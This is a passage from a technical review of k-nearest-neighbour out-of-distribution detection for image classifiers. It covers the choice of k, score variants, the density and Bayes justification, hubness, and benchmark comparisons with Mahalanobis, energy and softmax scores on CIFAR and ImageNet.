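| ID dataset | k | Training images per class | k as a share of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 5,000 | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 500 | 40% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | about 1,200 | about 80% |

A small k makes the score depend on a few training images. With k = 1, if the store contains one mislabelled or accidental picture of an unknown object, the detector will accept similar objects because they have a very close neighbour. A larger k is less sensitive to such images, but it can penalise small classes. If a class has only 30 training images and k is 50, at least 20 of the 50 nearest neighbours must come from other classes, so even typical members of the class may look unfamiliar.

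The table shows that k means something different on each dataset. On CIFAR-10, the 50th neighbour of an ordinary truck is probably another typical truck. On ImageNet, the 1,000th neighbour of a beagle may be an unusual beagle or a dog of a similar breed.

Sun and colleagues chose k using the validation method from *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. On ImageNet, the k chosen this way also performed best on the OOD test sets. When they stored only a random 1% of the training features, they reduced k in proportion, from 1,000 to 10, because a sparser store has fewer neighbours within any given distance.

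The best k also depends on the validation data. Kim and Yoon, who also stored 1% of the features, tuned k on the validation sets of *OpenOOD v1.5* and got 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100 and 3 for ImageNet. These are equivalent to 300, 100 and 300 with the full training set. The scaled CIFAR-10 value is six times the one Sun and colleagues used, and the scaled ImageNet value is less than a third of theirs. An operator who changes the dataset, network or store size should therefore not simply copy a published k.

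The score can also be the average distance to the k nearest neighbours, rather than the distance to the k-th alone. In the earlier example with k = 3, the average is 0.321. Sun and colleagues compared the two on ImageNet, using the best k for each, and found similar average performance over four OOD datasets. They preferred the k-th distance because their theoretical argument applies to it directly.

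### Different scores with the same name

Papers and software use the name "KNN" for several scores that differ from the original in ways that can affect results.

The comparison by Sun and colleagues suggests that averaging the distances to the neighbours, instead of using only the k-th distance, makes little difference, at least on ImageNet. Their main score is the k-th distance, although *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) describes their method as an average distance. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) use the average distance to 20 or 50 neighbours on normalised features when they test detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials.

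Leaving out normalisation is more serious. In pytorch-ood, a Python library of OOD detectors, *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.knn* cites the paper by Sun and colleagues as its basis, but the code returns the distance to the single nearest neighbour and does not normalise the features. Users can normalise them beforehand or select cosine distance, but the number of neighbours is fixed at one.

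*Catalyst* (Hassan and colleagues) and *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) both define KNN as an average distance between unnormalised features. In the *DAVIS* experiments, KNN had an average FPR95 of 69.1% on a Swin-B transformer, which fell to 37.2% when the features also included information about variation within the image. Going by that definition, neither figure is a result for the normalised k-th distance, and it is unclear how much of the improvement would remain after normalisation.

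*Open Horizons* (2025) subtracts the average training feature from every feature, normalises the results, and then averages the distance to five neighbours. Subtracting the average can greatly change the angles between features. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 and a distance of 0.2 after ordinary normalisation. If the average feature is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and are 2 apart.

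*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) measures the k-th nearest-neighbour distance between logit vectors instead of penultimate features. With ten classes, the score compares ten numbers per image instead of several hundred, so it cannot use information that the last layer removed. The paper also describes a version called "kNN+", which finds the k-th distance within each class, takes the smallest and subtracts the average of the others. Sun and colleagues use the similar name "KNN+" for their ordinary score on a network trained with SupCon.

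### From distance to density

Sun and colleagues justify the score as an estimate of how densely ID features fill the space around a new image. They derive this estimate by counting neighbours.

Let n be the number of stored features. Of these, k lie within distance r_k of the new feature, so this neighbourhood contains about k/n of the ID probability. Normalised features with m entries lie on the surface of a sphere, and that surface has m − 1 dimensions, just as the surface of the Earth has two. A small patch of radius r on it has a volume of about c × r^(m−1), where c depends only on the number of dimensions. Density is probability divided by volume:

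estimated ID density = (k/n) / (c × r_k^(m−1)) = k / (c × n × r_k^(m−1))

With m = 2, the features lie on a circle, and a neighbourhood of radius r is an arc of length about 2r, so c = 2. Suppose the store holds 100 features and k is 5. If the fifth-nearest neighbour of an image is 0.1 away, the estimated density is 5 / (2 × 100 × 0.1), or 0.25. If it is 0.5 away, the estimate is 0.05.

Because k, n, c and m are the same for every image, a larger distance always means a lower estimated density. Thresholding the distance is therefore equivalent to thresholding the estimated density, so the detector never has to compute the density. This helps because the estimate is extremely sensitive to distance when there are many dimensions. With 512 features, a 1% larger distance makes the estimated density about 160 times smaller.

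*Analysis of KNN Density Estimation* (Zhao and Lai, 2020) uses k − 1 instead of k in the formula, which makes the estimate nearly correct on average where the density is uniform across the neighbourhood. For a fixed k, this multiplies every estimate by the same factor, so it does not affect detection.

### The link to the Bayes-optimal rule

Low ID density alone does not prove that an image is OOD. That also depends on how common OOD images are and where their features lie. Suppose a fraction ε of incoming images is OOD. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an image with feature z is ID:

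P(ID given z) = (1 − ε) × p_in(z) / [(1 − ε) × p_in(z) + ε × p_out(z)]

Here p_in and p_out are the densities of ID and OOD features. The Bayes-optimal rule accepts an image if this probability is at least some level β, which the operator chooses based on how serious each kind of mistake is. No other rule based on z has a lower expected loss.

The density of OOD features is unknown, so Sun and colleagues assume that it has a constant value c₀ wherever the ID density is low and is zero everywhere else. With this assumption, they prove that the kNN rule makes exactly the same decisions as the Bayes rule with estimated densities, provided that the distance threshold is:

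threshold = [(1 − β)(1 − ε)k / (β × ε × c × n × c₀)]^(1/(m−1))

If 10% of images in the circle example are OOD, c₀ is 0.2 and β is 0.8, the formula gives a distance threshold of 0.281. The image whose fifth neighbour is 0.1 away therefore passes. For the image whose fifth neighbour is 0.5 away, the probability of being ID is 0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2), or 0.69. This is below 0.8, so both rules reject it.

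Operators normally cannot use this formula because ε and c₀ are unknown, so they set the threshold from ID images instead. The theorem implies that this threshold is optimal for some combination of β, ε and c₀, if the other assumptions hold and the density estimates are accurate.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The assumption about where OOD features can occur already contains much of the theorem's conclusion. Sun and colleagues assume that these features occur only where the ID density is below a certain level, and they choose the level that makes the theorem hold. The kNN detector starts rejecting images at that same level. In the circle example, the assumption rules out any OOD image whose fifth-nearest neighbour is closer than 0.281. An unknown animal that looks almost exactly like a training class would violate this assumption.

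The assumption that OOD features are evenly spread is also doubtful. Sun and colleagues chose it to assume as little as possible about unknown inputs. But Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* that a self-driving car may well encounter an unfamiliar type of vehicle but will practically never see a satellite image. In their experiments, OOD images that arrived close together in time formed coherent groups in feature space. Each test stream took its OOD images from a single dataset, which makes grouping more likely, but a real camera in one place would also see related things.

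If OOD features cluster, ID density alone is not enough to make the best decision. Two images may be equally far from their nearest ID neighbours, while OOD images are 100 times more common around one than around the other. The Bayes rule would treat them differently, but kNN gives them the same score.

The theorem also uses estimated densities, so matching the true Bayes rule requires accurate estimates. Zhao and Lai prove that, for d dimensions, the expected total error is at most a constant multiple of:

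(k/n)^(1/d) + 1/√k

The first term depends on the size of the neighbourhood, because the density may change between its centre and its edge. The second comes from chance variation in the neighbours' positions. Sun and colleagues cite this result with d = m − 1, in a slightly stronger form than Zhao and Lai prove.

For CIFAR-10, with k = 50, n = 50,000 and m = 512, the first term is 0.001^(1/511), or about 0.987. It would be 1 if the neighbourhood contained the whole training set, so 50,000 images barely reduce it. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 50 × 10^511 images, whereas with m = 3 it would take 5,000. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, with 2,048 features and k = 1,000, the first term is about 0.997. The constant in front of the term is unknown, so these numbers don't estimate the actual error, but they show that the result guarantees very little for feature stores of realistic size.

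Real features may vary mainly in far fewer directions, which would make the estimate better than this calculation suggests. Kim and Yoon describe a tendency called neural collapse, in which training pulls the features of each class towards a single point. With ten classes, the differences between these points span at most nine dimensions. For d = 9, the first term would be 0.46, which is smaller but still large. However, the proof does not cover this case, because it assumes a density spread over all the dimensions.

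Zhao and Lai's bound also assumes that the density stays above some positive minimum wherever ID data occur. They explain that the estimate becomes unreliable where the density approaches zero, because the k-th neighbour is then far away and the neighbourhood covers regions with very different densities. An OOD detector has to work in these sparse regions. Detection only requires ranking inputs correctly by density, so kNN can still work well there even if its density estimates are inaccurate, but the evidence for this has to come from experiments.

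### The Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance, which kNN was meant to improve on, uses a Gaussian distribution for each class instead of stored features. It also assumes that all classes spread out in the same way around their averages. Setting it up requires the average feature μ of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary in each direction within a class. For a feature z, the distance to a class is:

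Mahalanobis distance = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The score is the smallest of these distances over all classes. The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ sets the weight of each direction. If the variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, a deviation of 2 from the class average contributes 2²/4 = 1 in the first direction and 2²/0.25 = 16 in the second. The kNN score weights both deviations equally.

The original 2018 version by Lee and colleagues slightly changed the image to bring it closer to the nearest class, computed the distance at several layers of the network, and combined the results with learned weights. Researchers now mostly use only the features from the penultimate layer and leave the image unchanged.

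Sun and colleagues rejected the Gaussian model based on a statistical test, but with thousands of images per class, this kind of test can pick up deviations too small to affect detection. To find out which deviations do affect it, Müller and Hein compared real features from SwinV2-B, an accurate ImageNet transformer on which the Mahalanobis distance works poorly, with samples from the fitted Gaussians. The real features varied much more in length than the samples, both between and within classes.

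This variation directly affected the scores. Images with short features got small Mahalanobis distances whether they were ID or OOD, so the detector accepted many OOD images. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the OOD features and got worse when they shortened them. Plain images, such as a uniformly coloured square, tend to produce short features, which helps explain why the Mahalanobis distance sometimes fails on inputs that should be easy to detect.

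Mahalanobis++ uses the same normalisation step as kNN. It divides every feature by its length before computing the class averages and the covariance matrix, and does the same to each new feature. On SwinV2-B, this made the features more nearly Gaussian and the spread of the classes more similar. FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. The original version failed to reliably detect 10 of 17 types of artificial image, such as noise, while the normalised version detected all 17.

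Normalisation improved the average FPR95 on 41 of the 44 ImageNet networks. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with a carefully selected combination of image augmentation and regularisation. Their feature lengths were already close to what the Gaussian model predicts, so normalisation had little to correct.

The table compares the FPR95 of the two versions with that of kNN. Each row averages over several OOD datasets, and only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

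| Source and ID dataset | Networks | kNN | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Hein, ImageNet-1K | 44 | 48.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| Müller and Hein, CIFAR-100 | 8 | 50.9% | 52.5% | 44.1% |
| Kim and Yoon, ImageNet-1K | 3 | 63.1% | 62.9% | 47.4% |
| Kim and Yoon, CIFAR-100 | 1 | 78.7% | 90.7% | 70.3% |
| Kim and Yoon, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 45.7% | 66.5% | 49.6% |

Mahalanobis++, which applies the Mahalanobis distance to normalised features, had a lower FPR95 than kNN on all 44 ImageNet networks. In the original comparison, with ordinary cross-entropy training, Sun and colleagues compared kNN on normalised features with the Mahalanobis distance on raw ones, so their detector differed both in normalising and in dropping the Gaussian model. On Kim and Yoon's ImageNet ResNet-50, FPR95 was 83.9% for the raw Mahalanobis distance, 61.4% for kNN and 45.1% for Mahalanobis++. Normalisation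 alone was enough to bring the Mahalanobis distance's FPR95 below kNN's, so the Gaussian model was not the main reason the raw distance did worse.

The evidence on whether kNN beats Mahalanobis-based scores on SupCon networks is mixed. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet tests, kNN beat SSD+, which applies the Mahalanobis distance to normalised features, by almost 25 points. On the SupCon network that Müller and Hein tested, Mahalanobis++ did slightly better than kNN, scoring 44.5% against 47.0% (lower is better). The two studies used different OOD datasets.

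Most of the advantage of Mahalanobis++ over kNN on ImageNet seems to come from comparing images with class averages instead of individual training images. When Kim and Yoon replaced the covariance weighting with ordinary Euclidean distance to the nearest class average, mean AUROC fell only from 87.8% to 87.4%. kNN reached 83.4%, but their kNN detector used just 1% of the training features, which may have put it at some disadvantage.

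On CIFAR-10, kNN beat Mahalanobis++ on both metrics, with an AUROC of 91.8% against 90.8%. Kim and Yoon's own method, MahaVar, narrows this gap by also using the distances to the other classes. An ID image is usually close to one class average and far from the rest, so its distances vary more between classes than those of an OOD image. Adding a small multiple of the variance of these distances to the Mahalanobis++ score raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 91.1%, still below kNN, and reduced FPR95 on ImageNet from 47.4% to 44.7%.

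## Which inputs each score misses

A network with three features and two classes is enough to show how softmax, energy and nearest-neighbour distance can flag different inputs. Suppose the classes are "cat" and "truck", with last-layer weights of (1, 0, 0) for cat and (0, 1, 0) for truck, and no bias terms. The cat logit is then the first feature and the truck logit is the second, while the third feature affects neither. A typical cat photograph has the features (10, 1, 0).

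The last column of the table gives the distance of each of the four OOD images from the typical cat after normalisation. Typical truck features, such as (1, 10, 0), are no closer to any of these images.

| Input | Features | Maximum softmax probability | Energy score | Normalised distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat (ID) | (10, 1, 0) | 0.9999 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Short | (3, 0.3, 0) | 0.94 | 3.1 | 0 |
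| In between | (9, 9, 0) | 0.50 | 9.7 | 0.67 |
| Sideways | (9, 1, 9) | 0.9997 | 9.0 | 0.76 |
| Look-alike | (10, 1, 0) | 0.9999 | 10.0 | 0 |

Suppose the thresholds accept a softmax probability of at least 0.9, an energy score of at least 8 and a distance of at most 0.5.

The short input's feature vector points in the same direction as the cat's, so its distance is zero. Its small logits reduce the energy score to 3.1 but leave the softmax probability at 0.94, so only the energy score rejects it. A uniformly coloured picture might produce such features.

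The in-between input has two logits of 9. Softmax splits the probability equally between the two classes, so the softmax score rejects the image. The distance score also rejects it, because its direction is about 39 degrees from either class. The energy score accepts the image because a second large logit raises the score.

The sideways input has logits of 9 and 1, much like a cat's. It differs in the third feature, which affects the distance but not the logits. Real networks can have many directions in feature space that leave every logit unchanged. An ImageNet ResNet-50 turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, so it has at least 1,048 independent directions of this kind. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 has only 768 features for the same 1,000 classes, so it may have none.

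*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) presents a detector that separately scores the part of the features not aligned with the predicted class's weights. ImageNet-O, a set of images outside the ImageNet classes, may be a real example of inputs that differ from the training data mainly in that part. In the paper's tests on ImageNet-O with a ResNet-50, kNN had an AUROC of 89.1%, compared with 75.0% for energy.

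All three scores accept a look-alike, such as a dog that the network represents exactly like a cat. Changing k, adjusting the thresholds or combining the scores cannot separate the dog from a real cat, because both get the same scores.

### Uncertain labels and confident mistakes

Features between the cat and truck classes could also come from a photograph of a cat sitting on a truck. Both objects belong to training classes, so rejecting this image would be a mistake. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* uses such mistakes to argue that neither confidence nor distance measures whether an input belongs to the training distribution.

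The paper tests this on ImageNet photographs to which human annotators had assigned several correct labels. Logit-based scores indicated much lower confidence for these photographs than for other ID images. The OOD data came from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes in the larger ImageNet-21K that do not overlap with the 1,000 training classes. When only the photographs with several labels served as ID data, AUROC was around 60%.

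Classifiers can also be confident about OOD images. LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, was trained to distinguish automobiles from trucks and labelled many dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. For ImageNet classifiers, logit-based scores performed close to chance on the "striped" class of the Textures dataset. Contaminated data may partly explain that result, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found a zebra in a picture with that label, and a confident prediction of "zebra" would be correct for such an image.

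Larger networks make fewer of these errors, but still make many. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, softmax had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. On ImageNet-OOD, its FPR95 was 77.4% with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. The maximum logit's FPR95 fell further, from 80.4% to 44.8%, but it still missed almost half of the OOD images.

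Distance scores have a different limitation that would remain even if they estimated the ID density perfectly. The paper gives an example in which each input is a single number. ID inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ID density is the same at −2 and 2, but OOD inputs are about 3,000 times as common at 2 as at −2. Ranking inputs by their ID density gives an AUROC of 85.5%, while treating larger numbers as more likely to be OOD gives 92.1%. A kNN detector with unlimited training data would approach the 85.5%. To do better, the operator would have to know which side the OOD inputs are on.

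### When OOD features overlap with ID features

Some OOD images may be close to the look-alike in the example, with features that barely differ from those of ID images. To estimate how serious this problem is, the researchers behind *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* built an "oracle" that learns from real OOD examples:

1. Take a network trained on ImageNet-1K and compute the features of ID images and of images from one OOD dataset.
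2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of features apart.
3. Measure its AUROC on ID and OOD images held out from this training.

The first experiment tested the oracle on two ResNets and two vision transformers, with ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist as the OOD datasets. On the harder datasets, even the oracle could not clearly separate in-distribution from OOD inputs. A second experiment used twelve models of different sizes and found that, on ImageNet-OOD, the features became easier to separate only very slowly as the models grew. The oracle's AUROC was still below 95% with the largest model, DINOv2 ViT-G/14. The best of six standard detectors did worse than the oracle on every model.

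A feature-based detector can have a lower error than the oracle, although the paper treats the oracle's remaining error as a minimum. The oracle can only draw a flat boundary, which cannot separate a cluster of ID features from OOD features that surround it on all sides, but a nearest-neighbour distance can. On the other hand, the oracle has access to examples of the OOD data, which a real detector lacks. The oracle's AUROC is therefore a useful estimate of how separable the features are, but not a strict limit.

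A small experiment shows how overlap can arise. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it classified 95% of the test images correctly. When they used dogs as OOD data, the Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely better than chance. Fur, ears and four legs are enough to distinguish a cat from an airplane or a truck, so the network didn't have to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. In a two-dimensional plot, the dogs' features almost entirely covered the cats'.

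The paper's distance experiments all use the Mahalanobis distance, so the numbers do not apply directly to kNN. If dogs and cats have identical features, kNN and every logit-based score must fail too. But the plot shows only two of the directions in which the 512 features can vary, and the classes may differ in others. The raw Mahalanobis distance also handles varying feature lengths poorly, so kNN could do somewhat better than 53.7% on the same network.

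### Irrelevant directions

Distances between features may fail to separate ID images from OOD images even when the features contain the difference between them. That difference may lie in only a few directions, while the distance adds up variation from all of them.

Suppose ID features vary around their class average with a variance of 1 in every direction. With m directions, the squared distance from the average has a standard deviation of √(2m). An OOD image shifted by 4 in one direction has a squared distance 16 higher on average. With eight directions, the standard deviation is 4, so this increase is four standard deviations and is easy to detect. With 512 directions, the standard deviation is 32, so the same increase is only half a standard deviation.

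To measure this effect, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They applied it to the ID and OOD features together and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

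An operator cannot do the same, because both the directions and their number were chosen using the OOD images. With features from the small transformer ViT-S/16, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD also made detection considerably worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

The kNN score also includes irrelevant directions, but it lacks the Mahalanobis distance's variance weighting, so directions with little variation contribute little. Gradually removing this weighting from the Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-50 steadily raised AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, so the weighting caused part of that distance's weakness on the network. The 10-point gain is evidence that irrelevant directions matter, but it does not show how much they weaken kNN.

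### OOD images between neighbouring classes

Distance scores have a reputation for missing OOD images that resemble the training classes, and geometry gives one reason. In the opening example, cats and trucks are almost 80 degrees apart, which leaves a wide gap between them. Two similar dog breeds might be only 20 degrees apart, with ordinary photographs of each breed spread up to 15 degrees around its centre. An unknown breed halfway between them is 10 degrees from each centre, a normalised distance of 0.17. Members of the two known breeds can be up to 0.26 from their own centre, so the unknown breed looks more typical than some of them.

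A softmax threshold may catch the unknown breed, because its top probability is at most 0.5 if its two neighbours tie for the highest logit. But photographs of similar known breeds may also split the probability between several classes, so the threshold may reject them too.

In tests by Yang and colleagues with an ImageNet ResNet-50, kNN had an AUROC of 92.8% on Textures, compared with 84.9% for energy. On SSB-hard, whose classes are close to those of ImageNet, energy scored 70.3% and kNN scored 49.3%, no better than chance. The kNN detector stored only 1% of the training features, which may have exaggerated this gap. The gap nearly disappeared on CIFAR-100, where kNN used the full training set. There, kNN scored 77.1% and energy 79.2% with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, and kNN was slightly ahead with Tiny ImageNet.

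*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the weakness to unusual training images. Some stored features have extreme values. In one feature the researchers examined, these values were closer on average to near-OOD images than to ID images. An OOD image that resembles an unusual training image can therefore get a small distance.

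Their remedy, Feature Bank Enhancement (FBE), changes the feature store once, before any new images arrive:

1. Compute the average of each feature over all the stored training images.
2. Measure how far each stored value is from that average.
3. For each feature, choose a limit that a set percentage of these deviations stay within.
4. Move every stored value beyond the limit back to the limit.

If a feature has an average of 2 and a limit of 1.5, the allowed range is 0.5 to 3.5. A stored value of 6 becomes 3.5, and a value of 1 stays the same. The detector then applies its usual distance score to the altered store. FBE clips only the stored training features, whereas *ReAct* clips the features of new images before recomputing their logits.

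With an ImageNet ResNet-50, FBE reduced kNN's FPR95 on iNaturalist from 30.4% to about 24.8%. On Textures, performance stayed the same or improved slightly. *OpenOOD v1.5* classes iNaturalist as far-OOD, although Liu and colleagues treat it as near-OOD, the only such set in their ImageNet tests. kNN also detected it much more reliably than the scene photographs in the same tests, where its FPR95 was above 50%. The iNaturalist result therefore gives little reason to expect a similar gain on SSB-hard or NINCO.

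In the FBE paper's main comparison of scores on ImageNet, kNN has an average FPR95 of 38.9% over five OOD datasets. The 25.3% reported for FBE is for FBE applied to NNGuide, a score that combines energy with similarity to stored features. NNGuide alone reaches 27.9%, so most of the improvement over kNN comes from NNGuide.

The theoretical support for FBE is also limited. In a simulation, clipping the most extreme 5% of training values made a random training feature more likely to be closer to an ID feature than to an OOD feature. However, the simulation gave OOD features a wider spread than ID features, which does not fit an unknown breed whose features lie between those of two known ones. It also used the distance to one random training feature, while kNN uses the distance to the k-th nearest.

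Clipping might even harm some ID classes. FBE uses the same range for all classes, so if a feature is strong in only one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, about 0.1% of the stored images have high values for it, and almost any percentage limit would clip those values. New images of that class would keep their high values and end up further from their stored neighbours. This may be one reason the choice of limit matters. Liu and colleagues found that kNN's performance improved and then declined as they relaxed the limit, and they attribute the weaker results at strict limits to lost information.

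### Hubness

In high-dimensional data, a few points can be neighbours of a very large number of others. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) calls these points hubs and the tendency to produce them hubness. Points that are neighbours of few or no others are antihubs.

To measure hubness, researchers list the k nearest neighbours of every point and count how often each point appears in these lists. The average count is always k, but the counts can be very uneven. Radovanović and colleagues generated 10,000 random points from a bell-shaped distribution and used k = 5. The skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, was 0.1 in three dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

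For such data, hubs arise because two random vectors in high dimensions are almost at right angles when measured from the centre. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between them is then roughly the sum of their squared lengths. If a new vector has a squared length of 100 and two stored vectors have squared lengths of 90 and 110, the squared distances are about 190 and 210, whatever the new vector's direction, so the shorter stored vector is closer to almost every input.

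Normalisation removes this cause by making all the vectors the same length. In the same experiments, cosine distance produced no hubs on the bell-shaped data. But Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, found that hubness persists in real image features after normalisation. They explain that a point's nearest neighbours tend to lie in the direction where the data are denser, so points in dense regions appear in more neighbour lists. Real features still have dense regions after normalisation because they are not spread evenly over the sphere.

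Salvy and colleagues tested 17 combinations of datasets and pretrained networks, all but one for images, using k = 5. Before normalisation, the top 1% of points appeared in nearest-neighbour lists 8.8 times as often as the average point, and 20% of points appeared in none. After normalisation, these figures fell to 6.0 times and 12%. Without hubness, they would be slightly above two times and below 1%.

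These measurements do not show how much hubness harms OOD detection. Salvy and colleagues were studying how to evaluate image generators, and they used much smaller values of k than Sun and colleagues, who used up to 1,000 on ImageNet. The kNN score also depends on the distance to a neighbour, not on how many other inputs share that neighbour, so hubs cause missed detections only when they are close enough to OOD images to bring them within the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, for example, the detector still rejects an OOD image whose nearest neighbour is a hub at a distance of 0.9.

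The evidence for false alarms is more direct. *Hubs in Space* found that points in few neighbour lists tended to be far from their own k-th neighbour, and that distance is the kNN score. It also found that in evenly distributed synthetic data with no genuine outliers, the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew with the number of dimensions. Some ordinary ID images may therefore look unfamiliar only because the feature space has many dimensions.

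Yang and colleagues attribute kNN's failure on an ImageNet ViT-B/16 to hubness. With 1% of the training features stored, its average AUROC over eight OOD datasets was 44.8%, worse than chance. They do not report how often each stored feature appears as a neighbour, so their explanation remains untested. Their other results make it doubtful that hubness is the whole cause. AUROC rose to 77.8% when all the training features were stored, but hubness comes from the distribution of the data, and according to Salvy and colleagues, a larger sample does not remove it. A simple shortage of stored images does not fit the results either, because AUROC fell to 37.0% when the store grew from 1% to 10%. The hubness explanation could be tested directly by checking whether the OOD images that kNN misses share the same few stored neighbours, and whether correcting for hubness improves their detection.

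## Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

Nearest-neighbour and logit-based scores miss different images, so their ranking on a benchmark depends on which OOD images it contains. Two sets of experiments compare the two directly, each using the same network, trained with ordinary cross-entropy, for both types of score. *OpenOOD v1.5* covers four ID datasets and averages results over groups of OOD datasets. The original kNN paper by Sun and colleagues covers fewer ID datasets but reports results for each OOD dataset separately. The two sources are not fully independent, since Yiyou Sun and Yixuan Li co-wrote both.

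### The OpenOOD comparison

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1K, they used a single ready-made ResNet-50 from torchvision, a library of vision models. If a detector has settings such as k, the software tries several values and keeps the one with the best AUROC on separate validation images.

The table gives the AUROC of five scores. Each number is an average over the datasets in a group, so NINCO counts as much as SSB-hard, which is about eight times as large.

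| ID dataset | OOD group | Softmax | Maximum logit | Energy | ASH | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.03 | 87.52 | 87.58 | 75.27 | 90.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.73 | 91.10 | 91.21 | 78.49 | 92.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.27 | 81.05 | 80.91 | 78.20 | 80.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.76 | 79.67 | 79.77 | 80.58 | 82.40 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 83.34 | 82.90 | 82.50 | 82.38 | 81.57 |
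| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.13 | 91.11 | 90.86 | 93.90 | 93.16 |
| ImageNet-1K | near | 76.02 | 76.46 | 75.89 | 78.17 | 71.10 |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 85.23 | 89.57 | 89.47 | 95.74 | 90.18 |

On far-OOD data, kNN beats energy by 1.75 points on CIFAR-10, 2.63 on CIFAR-100, 2.30 on ImageNet-200 and 0.71 on ImageNet-1K. On near-OOD data, it leads by 3.06 points on CIFAR-10 but trails by 0.73 on CIFAR-100, 0.93 on ImageNet-200 and 4.79 on ImageNet-1K.

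Most of these gaps are larger than the variation between training runs. For near-OOD data on CIFAR-100, the standard deviation over the three runs was 0.15 points for kNN and 0.08 for energy, so the 0.73-point gap between them is probably real. The 0.09-point gap between kNN and softmax in the same row is not meaningful. Energy was less stable on CIFAR-10's far-OOD data, with a standard deviation of 0.92 compared with 0.14 for kNN. There was only one network for ImageNet-1K, so we cannot tell whether kNN's 0.71-point lead would hold after retraining.

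On far-OOD data, kNN beats the three plain logit scores but not activation shaping. On ImageNet-1K, ASH is 5.56 points ahead of kNN, and *ReAct* also beats kNN, with 93.67%. On CIFAR-10, however, ASH is the worst of the five scores and trails kNN by about 15 points on near-OOD data.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method wins everywhere. On near-OOD data, kNN ranks first of the 20 post-hoc methods they tested on CIFAR-10, but 15th of the 19 with results on ImageNet-1K. An operator who picked the top method on CIFAR-10 would therefore choose badly for ImageNet.

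Researchers can submit newer methods to OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), a public website with separate leaderboards for the four standard tests and two full-spectrum tests. New entries can change a method's rank, but not how kNN and energy compare on the networks above.

### Why kNN falls behind on near-OOD data

On near-OOD inputs, kNN does steadily worse relative to energy as the number of classes rises from 10 to 100, 200 and 1,000. This may be because more classes leave fewer empty regions in feature space, so an unknown object is more likely to be close to some training images. But the comparison covers only four datasets, which also differ in other ways.

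CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 provide the most controlled comparison. Both have 50,000 small training images, and Zhang and colleagues used the same architecture and training schedule for both, so a change of backbone cannot explain why kNN leads by 3.06 points on CIFAR-10 but trails by 0.73 on CIFAR-100. Other differences could explain it. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class instead of 5,000, and the network's accuracy is 77.25% instead of 95.06%. The near-OOD sets also differ, because each CIFAR dataset serves as OOD data for the other.

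kNN's deficit is slightly larger on ImageNet-200 than on CIFAR-100, even though the ImageNet-200 network labels many more of its test images correctly (86.37%). Lower accuracy alone therefore does not explain the deficit well.

ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K use the same OOD datasets, but the backbone changes from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50. The deficit grows from 0.93 to 4.79 points, which could be due to the additional classes, the different network, or both.

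In *Back to the Basics*, Kuan and Mueller (2022) trained ResNet-50s on the two CIFAR datasets. Their kNN score is the average cosine distance to the ten nearest training features. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, kNN had an AUROC of 93.90%, against 92.68% for softmax and 93.18% for the entropy of the predicted probabilities. With the datasets swapped, the figures were 80.41%, 78.64% and 80.01%. kNN can therefore beat softmax on near-OOD images even when the network is a ResNet-50. But Kuan and Mueller did not test energy or maximum logit, and their networks learned at most 100 classes.

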